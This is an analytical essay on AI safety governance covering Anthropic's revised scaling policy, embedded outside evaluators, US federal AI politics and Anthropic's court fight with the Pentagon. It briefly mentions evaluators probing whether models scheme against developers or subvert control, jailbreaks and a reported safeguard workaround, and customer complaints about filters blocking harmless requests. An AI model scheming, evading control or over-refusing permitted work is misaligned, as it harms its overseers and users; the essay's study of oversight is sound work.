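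A less familiar reason, given by Karnofsky (2026) in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that the old rules had begun to distort Anthropic's assessment of risk. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, at which point people generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something about as disruptive. Anyone assessing a model therefore knew that one possible answer could be extremely damaging to the company. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Such pressure could affect the results because the tests often could not establish whether a risk was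 low or high.

Unenforced safety promises generally give a company a reason to measure danger badly, because the company both does the measuring and bears the consequences of the result. A stricter promise strengthens that reason. Anthropic mostly dealt with this problem by reducing the consequences of an unwelcome finding. It could instead have had someone else do the measuring, and its new policy goes some way towards that by requiring outside review of its risk reports in certain circumstances.

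Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what, and that his own writing had always allowed for escape clauses. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the abandoned commitments included one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

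The critics seem right about what Anthropic led people to expect, and Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for that impression. But he doubts that any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. If he is right, the old promise would have failed the first time it required Anthropic to do so. His view is strong support for the first premise because he helped invent these policies and still defends them.

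California's SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made the change, and the company met the law's condition for weakening a framework by publishing the new version and its reasons the same day. The company addresses its legal duties in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, so the state may never have been able to enforce the promises Anthropic dropped.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep their discretion in a different way. Samadi explains that under OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, but the company's leaders make the final decision and may accept that risk. Google DeepMind's process also includes a step at which the company accepts the remaining risk. Either company can release a model that worries its own assessors without breaking its framework.

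Karnofsky expected honesty to come more easily once a finding no longer triggered such heavy consequences, but an early test was not encouraging. One threshold in the new policy is the point where AI could double the pace of AI progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still called a figure above two "plausible". The public learned of the difference because METR had read the private version.

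### What outside evaluators may see and publish

METR used to have much weaker access. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their best internal models, but METR could disclose only the non-public information they approved.

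In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR's access had begun. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

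On 5 November, METR published a study of Anthropic's pace of progress. Its staff had started work at the company on 12 August, before Anthropic announced these terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they spent eleven weeks there, doing work equivalent to two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data and took no payment.

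METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark gave 1.9, but the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

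Readers therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust. The chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in late November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The concern about accelerating rivals is reasonable, and it is partly about safety. Letting legislators read the evidence in confidence might have addressed it, but White did not offer this in the letter.

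OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and kept the right to redact confidential information and request delays in publication. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, will spend four months looking for signs that OpenAI's models try to subvert control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week on-site review of the company's internal alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

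Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

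Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo has already said that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

Safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the programme falls far short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he is glad OpenAI is doing it at all when nobody forced it to. He notes that OpenAI presented the assessments as fulfilling its accord with the White House and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. A company can let a promise lapse this way without announcing that it has dropped it.

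Even the Anthropic arrangement has been criticised. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written before the company published the terms, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the people it evaluates, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. The last objection is the most serious. Anthropic likens the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners, whereas METR can embarrass Anthropic only for as long as the company lets it stay.

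### Pressure from rivals, staff and customers

Imitation by rivals has been the most clearly successful outside pressure. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, though no law required them to. Anthropic credits its own example, but it has an interest in saying so, and governments were also encouraging such policies. Altman's pledge on evaluators also followed Amodei's, but what OpenAI then delivered suggests that rivals copy a promise more readily than they copy its substance.

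Promises can also change how a company works internally. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) on chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without something like the policy. Good protection required many busy departments to cooperate, and a publicly declared goal gave them a reason to. Once Anthropic had published a report on these safeguards, staff who wanted to loosen one would hear that they had to explain the change in the next update. The norm held without a regulator, but partly because people expected outsiders to read the explanation, so the case only partly contradicts the view that norms depend on exposure.

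Staff who leave have had less effect. The forum post *Comprehension Decay Went Live This Week* (2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards research lead resigned on 9 February 2026, warning of constant pressure to compromise values. The company released its weakened policy fifteen days later. Karnofsky, who thought the change was good for safety, had been pushing for it for about a year, so one resignation was unlikely to stop it. Employees can hardly enforce a norm by leaving if they disagree about what it requires. Employers can also penalize dissent, as OpenAI did with its former exit agreements and perhaps with its dismissal of three safety researchers in October.

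Customers put pressure on companies both for and against safety measures. They want reliable products, but Karnofsky also describes customers who complain when Anthropic's filters block harmless requests, and others who ask for exemptions. Investors stand to lose heavily from a pause, and a commenter on LessWrong pointed out that some of the people defending the new policy stand to gain from Anthropic's stock-market listing. Insurers could in principle demand confidential evidence of safety before they cover a developer, but Anthropic's account of what its policy achieved does not mention insurers.

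Companies do not always put commercial interest first. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in the same period and kept its limits on military use. That refusal put its government business at risk, but Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers with a pause lasting years.

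## How party politics reaches AI safety bodies and rules

Congress has put little federal AI policy into statute, so a president can change most of it almost as easily as a company can change its own safety promises. A governing party can repeal rules, challenge states that write their own, or press developers in private, and its donors can spend on elections. Most of these methods are lawful, and it is harder to show that any of them amounts to partisan pressure than critics of the Trump administration sometimes suggest.

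### Repeal and renaming

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. Donald Trump campaigned on a promise to repeal the order and revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. This ended the developers' legal duty to report, but it did not affect the voluntary promises they had made to the Biden White House, which never depended on the order.

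In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, dropping the word "safety" from its name. A few months earlier, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The political scientists Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff mention both events in *How New Issues Become Polarized* as signs that AI policy is changing.

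The institute continued to test models after it was renamed CAISI. According to Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, CAISI kept the institute's earlier agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, after renegotiating them to fit the administration's AI Action Plan. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had joined, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. The administration disliked the phrase "AI safety", but it extended pre-release testing to more developers than its predecessor had.

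Two less visible changes in June 2026 may matter more. Trump gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the power to decide which models need special handling, and officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Tillipman thinks CAISI should have had the power to decide, because the NSA will apply a classified standard that outsiders cannot examine. Neither change obviously helps Republicans against Democrats, but both would make it harder to notice decisions that do.

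### The campaign against state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The privacy group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, describes bipartisan opposition that included 40 state attorneys general and hundreds of legislators. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, which worried officials in California, which has the most AI regulations of any state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

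The order could not cancel those laws. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule known as pre-emption, but an executive order alone does not, as the law firm Manatt explains in *The Coming AI Preemption War*. Trump instead told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal rules on deceptive practices might override state ones, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*.

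The administration also threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous. Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026), from an anonymous website, puts the sum at $42 billion. That looks like the whole broadband programme's budget, so the amount at stake is probably smaller.

Manatt's lawyers call the legal theories behind the campaign "powerful in the abstract but fragile or untested in application". One theory is that a state rule about what a model may output compels speech and so violates the First Amendment. The task force also works slowly. The law firm Baker Botts points out in *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* that a company's obligations don't change until Commerce refers a law, the Justice Department sues, and a judge grants an injunction.

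The Justice Department set up the task force on 9 January 2026, and its first visible action was against Colorado, according to a post on LexBlog. Colorado's 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination when using AI in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes it as the broadest state measure of its kind, and it was the only law that Trump's order named.

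xAI sued on 9 April. It argued that the law compelled speech, regulated businesses outside Colorado, was too vague and violated equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, objected to making models "alter truthful output to comply with DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported.

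No judge ruled on those arguments. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement in which xAI postponed its request for an injunction and Colorado's attorney general promised not to enforce the law until two weeks after a ruling on that request, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement. It mostly requires companies to be open about automated decisions, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

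Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the change to complaints from the federal government and industry. That makes Colorado the administration's one clear success, achieved through the legislature. It is unclear how much credit the Justice Department deserves, because Polis already had doubts about state regulation and had publicly supported the ten-year moratorium.

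xAI lost its early requests in two other states. A federal court refused to block California's law on disclosing training data, and by July 2026 the state was asking an appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on tools that make fake nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department backed the company there too.

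Judge Donovan Frank refused an injunction in the Minnesota case on 4 September. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did so mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed before suing, and he did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. He noted that the state had passed the ban "democratically and nearly unanimously" (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). xAI appealed the day of the ruling.

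Federal support has therefore not yet won xAI a contested ruling in any of these cases, though none of them tests a frontier safety law. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* listed California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws the administration might target. The complaint about altering truthful output fits Colorado's old law much better than SB 53. A challenge to SB 53 would more likely attack its duty to publish.

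In July 2026 the administration issued another proposal against state AI laws, a proposal that still mentioned the Colorado act legislators had repealed two months earlier (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since the December order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

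### From a cancelled signing to an unpublished framework

The administration has had more success with developers than with states, and has mostly dealt with developers informally. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and the White House intervened in the model's release without specific legal authority. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, Anthropic could in theory have ignored the White House's request, but doing so would have risked worsening its relations with a government that had already designated it a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

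Officials then drafted an executive order that would have given such reviews a regular procedure. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that in May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly warned him that voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

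The draft order was mild and explicitly ruled out a mandatory licence. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and could give the government access for 90 days before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a 90-day wait is a real disadvantage in a fast-moving race and that CAISI might not have had enough staff to cope. But they think that dropping the order would leave the government dealing with each company through back channels, with no stable rules.

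Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that cut the access period to 30 days. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, were still in charge. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the opposite view, that the order was a fairly major win for the administration's safety faction because the shorter period was the only big change. The second reading seems closer to the truth because the review process survived.

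Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models. The company had to withdraw Mythos and Fable, the version it sold to the public, and did not restore them until 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says officials apparently acted because Amazon had reported a way around the model's safeguards. The article calls the decision arbitrary because officials had used no formal test or agreed threshold, and says it was hard to tell whether they were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, thought the episode might preview how the new order would work.

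OpenAI's experience makes the vindictive explanation less convincing. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It launched the model widely after the administration approved on 8 July. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this as evidence that the new policy covered the whole industry. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government still treated the two companies differently, since it made a request to OpenAI but gave Anthropic an order.

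The administration finished its review framework in August and decided not to publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for the text (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). People briefed at the White House described parts of the framework to Axios for *Scoop*. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30-day review, developers must store the model securely and log everyone who uses it. Several parts of the administration are involved in the review, and no single office runs it.

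### Why critics call this licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, makes the fullest argument that these steps amount to licensing. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, published it. Conner argues that the president now controls the standards models must meet, who can use them early and when the public gets them, although no single step created a licence. Other developers could see from the June action against Anthropic what might happen if they refused. In an October article for the law and national security journal *Lawfare*, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to its text.

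Tillipman, also in *Lawfare*, argues that the compulsion comes through government contracts. An agency can score bidders higher for having taken part in the review, and later make participation a condition of bidding. Similarly, a federal review programme for cloud security began as guidance and became a practical requirement for selling to the government, and Congress eventually wrote it into law. Contractors pass such requirements on to their suppliers, so a developer could face them without a federal contract of its own.

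The Department of Energy already uses contracts this way for a political priority. After Trump issued an order against "woke AI", the department wrote the administration's "unbiased AI" principles into its contracts and made compliance material to whether a company is eligible to win a contract and be paid. The terms also bind subcontractors. This is a lawful way to carry out a president's policy, but officials could use the same method to reward developers whose models suited the governing party.

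Critics on the right have reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the June order a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that Trump's team seemed set to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's had. The James Madison Institute, a free-market policy group, warned that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

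The administration maintains that the system is voluntary. The June order says nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, and the August framework says nothing in it restricts open models after release. Some outsiders accept this. *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), from the law and economics centre ICLE, praised the order for rejecting mandatory licences but warned that the review could still favour established companies. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private.

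No law here requires a licence, which is normally a permission without which a company may not act. A better test of the claim of de facto licensing is what happens to a developer that refuses to show officials a covered model before releasing it. If the developer suffered nothing, the claim would look much weaker. An article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop the administration from imposing permits without a statute. An informal request is much harder to challenge, because a company that complies has usually decided not to sue.

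Conner concedes that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos. He worries that under a secret system, officials could, for example, give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. This example is hypothetical and isn't evidence that anyone has done it, but it shows that officials could use a process built for security reviews, with very little change, to help a party, and that the public might not find out.

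### Campaign money

Donors can also shape AI rules by helping to elect the people who write them. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours a light national standard over separate state laws.

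Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a Democratic legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The governor still signed the act a month later, after negotiating changes. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Two former congressmen, one Republican and one Democrat, lead the group.

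Both networks support candidates from both parties, so this spending looks more like rival parts of an industry seeking influence than like one party attacking an institution. Its effect is hard to judge from the 2026 election results, because a super PAC that backs likely winners will have a good record even if its advertisements changed no votes. It may have more influence over legislators it never attacked, if they drop a bill after seeing what happened to a colleague.

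### Whether AI safety has become a party issue

If voters and politicians split along party lines over AI safety, a governing party would have more reason to attack safety norms and less to fear from its own supporters. Jacobson and colleagues studied how such splits begin. In December 2021 they invited all 7,355 US state legislators to take a survey, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. They also used votes, hearings and testimony to trace four episodes of AI lawmaking in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

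The survey found that the parties largely agreed in general terms. About 65% of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between the parties. 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern rather than problems that would be fairly easy to solve. The parties were also about equally likely to support making companies assess the risks of certain AI products, although only 45% of all the legislators did.

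Agreement fell when the questions turned to who should enforce the rules, or to policing and war:

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

The lawmaking episodes followed a similar pattern. Idaho's legislature voted unanimously to open pretrial release algorithms to public inspection, but only after the sponsor dropped a requirement to prove them free of bias. Illinois passed a bipartisan law in 2019 that made employers tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race. Colorado's Democrats passed a law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms without Republican votes. The next year, some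 Republicans who had opposed that law supported limits on facial recognition, after six academics gave evidence in favour.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that early agreement depended on keeping AI away from issues the parties already fought over. They warn that some of this agreement was "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accepted a weak rule to prevent a stronger one and Democrats accepted it as a first step. The survey had a response rate of about 2% and somewhat over-represented Republicans, and the case studies cover only bills that passed. All the evidence predates ChatGPT's effect on politics. But the results suggest that limits on military AI are more exposed to party conflict than testing or publication, at least among state legislators.

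Public concern about AI remained similar across the parties for some time after that. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Republicans had more trust in the government to regulate AI well, perhaps because their party was in power. However, Jacobson and colleagues cite other recent research that found growing partisan divides on how to govern AI.

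Some of the sharpest disagreements are inside the Republican Party. Days before the cancelled signing in May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures aligned with Trump's movement asked him to make testing of advanced models mandatory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, while Sacks opposed it. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to require federal evaluation of advanced models before deployment. Together with the Senate's 99 to 1 vote, this is strong evidence that AI safety is not one party's cause. The parties differ more over how much power to give regulators.

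### The case that this is ordinary politics

Supporters of the administration can point out that Trump told voters he would repeal Biden's order, won, and repealed it. Biden had created the policy without a statute, so his successor could end it without one. If the old priorities had survived the election, a defeated party would have kept setting policy. Supporters can defend the renaming of the AI Safety Institute on the same grounds.

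Earlier AI policy also reflected one party's priorities. Biden's order dealt with equity and civil rights as well as dangerous capabilities, and Colorado's law regulated algorithmic discrimination, the subject that most reliably split legislators in the study by Jacobson and colleagues. Republicans did not start the political conflict over such rules. They can also reasonably object that a few large states may set policy for the whole country, which is a good argument for a national law, but Congress has refused to pass one that only blocks the states.

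Both parties have also put informal pressure on technology companies. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary AI commitments that no statute required, and Biden officials urged social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19. Republican-led states and other plaintiffs sued over the posts, but in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court held that they lacked standing, largely because they could not link particular removals to official pressure.

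The comparison is a better defence of using requests than of what happened in 2026. Biden's officials published the AI commitments, so voters and rival companies could read and criticise them. Trump's officials kept their framework secret, and had already shown with Anthropic that they could take a model off the market. The *Murthy* ruling may now protect Trump's administration as it protected Biden's. A customer or researcher who lost access to a model would have to show that the government caused the loss, even if the developer said it had agreed freely.

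## Courts as a check on government power over AI

When developers complied with the White House's requests in 2026, courts had no dispute to decide. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and its two lawsuits are the fullest test so far of whether courts can restrain an American government that uses AI. One court ruled that officials had illegally punished the company for its speech, but another let officials keep Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

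### What a court needs before it can restrain the government

To sue the government, a person or company must first have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the government caused and that a court order could relieve. Anthropic easily qualified because it stood to lose billions of dollars. People who fear AI surveillance would find standing much harder to prove. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge a surveillance programme because they could not show that the government was intercepting their communications. Keeping a programme secret can therefore prevent courts from reviewing it.

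The court must also have jurisdiction, the legal power to hear that kind of case. Congress can send a dispute to a particular court, set a short deadline or bar review. A plaintiff with a single grievance may have to split it between courts, as Anthropic did.

If the plaintiff wins, the judge needs an effective remedy. An injunction orders officials to do something or to stop doing it, while vacatur cancels an agency's decision. Judges rarely give orders to a president personally, so they usually direct them at the agencies that carry out the president's instructions. A remedy may still come too late or protect only the plaintiff.

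Finally, officials have to comply. A judge can hold them in contempt and fine or even jail them, but depends on the executive branch to enforce the order.

### How a contract dispute became a security designation

Defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company gave them looser terms than it gave other customers, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a contract worth up to $200 million.

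That autumn the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

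Both sides also argued in public. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts. Later that month Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI surveillance and weapons.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since the designation would treat the company as a danger and compelling it to supply Claude would treat it as indispensable. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

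The next afternoon President Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using technology from Anthropic, which he called a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to make the designation, and that no military contractor could do business with the company.

The department wrote its justification afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, produced a four-page risk memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

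### Why two courts heard the dispute

Hegseth used two laws that sound alike but differ in wording and in where a company can challenge them:

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest kind of harm | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
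| Where a company can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation set aside, 27 August | Designation upheld, 25 September |

Under the 2018 act, a company has 60 days from notice to file (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed in both courts on 9 March.

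In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. She expressly left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay.

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. All three judges joined the order, including the one who later dissented. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This left Anthropic with relief from most of the government's actions against it, but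 not from exclusion by the Pentagon.

### Whether the Pentagon punished speech

Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety. They disagreed about whether that advocacy caused the punishment.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, thought Anthropic's refusal of the contract term led to the designation. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he pointed out that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a large contract and sought more business even though the company had argued for safety restrictions since its founding. Negotiations also continued after Amodei's January essay, and Hegseth acted only after Anthropic finally refused the term. Katsas acknowledged the insults in Hegseth's post but read it as mainly a complaint about access to the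 models.

Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same sequence of events. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling the company untrustworthy, so she did not think they alone could explain the change. The public quarrel was new, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way regardless, and she found that it had not proved this.

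The dates don't show whether Anthropic's refusal or its public criticism triggered the designation, because its final refusal and sharpest criticism came in the same statement. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view, since it implies that signing would have prevented the designation. But it also weakens the security case, because signing a contract would hardly make a company safe if it was likely to sabotage military software. The most plausible reading is that the Pentagon wanted the contract term, used a security label as leverage, and made the punishment broad and public because Anthropic had argued in public. If so, Katsas was largely right about the trigger, and Lin was right that the security rationale was a pretext.

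The courts were also reviewing different government actions. Lin reviewed the ban covering all federal agencies, including the one that oversees housing finance, and the order that military contractors cut even their non-military ties with Anthropic. A disagreement over a Pentagon contract term does not explain either measure. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 act.

Trump's language about the "radical left" is the best evidence that party loyalty played a part. But he uses similar words for many opponents, and neither court had to decide whether the punishment served the Republican Party. At a hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

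### What counts as a supply-chain risk

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as sabotage and hacking. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions had attributed the threat to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Anthropic had stated openly what it would not allow and had offered to leave. Lin thought treating a stubborn negotiator as a potential saboteur would remove any limit on the secretary's power.

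In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit applied a more broadly worded statute. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks could "manipulate" the product so as to deny its function to the military. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He added that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The two rulings are therefore compatible on the meaning of the statutes.

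Leading developers routinely train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. If such training can meet the definition whatever its motive, as Katsas's reading implies, many developers probably meet it already, and the secretary chooses which of them to exclude. The act still requires him to find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available, but these requirements limit him only to the extent that courts are willing to examine his findings.

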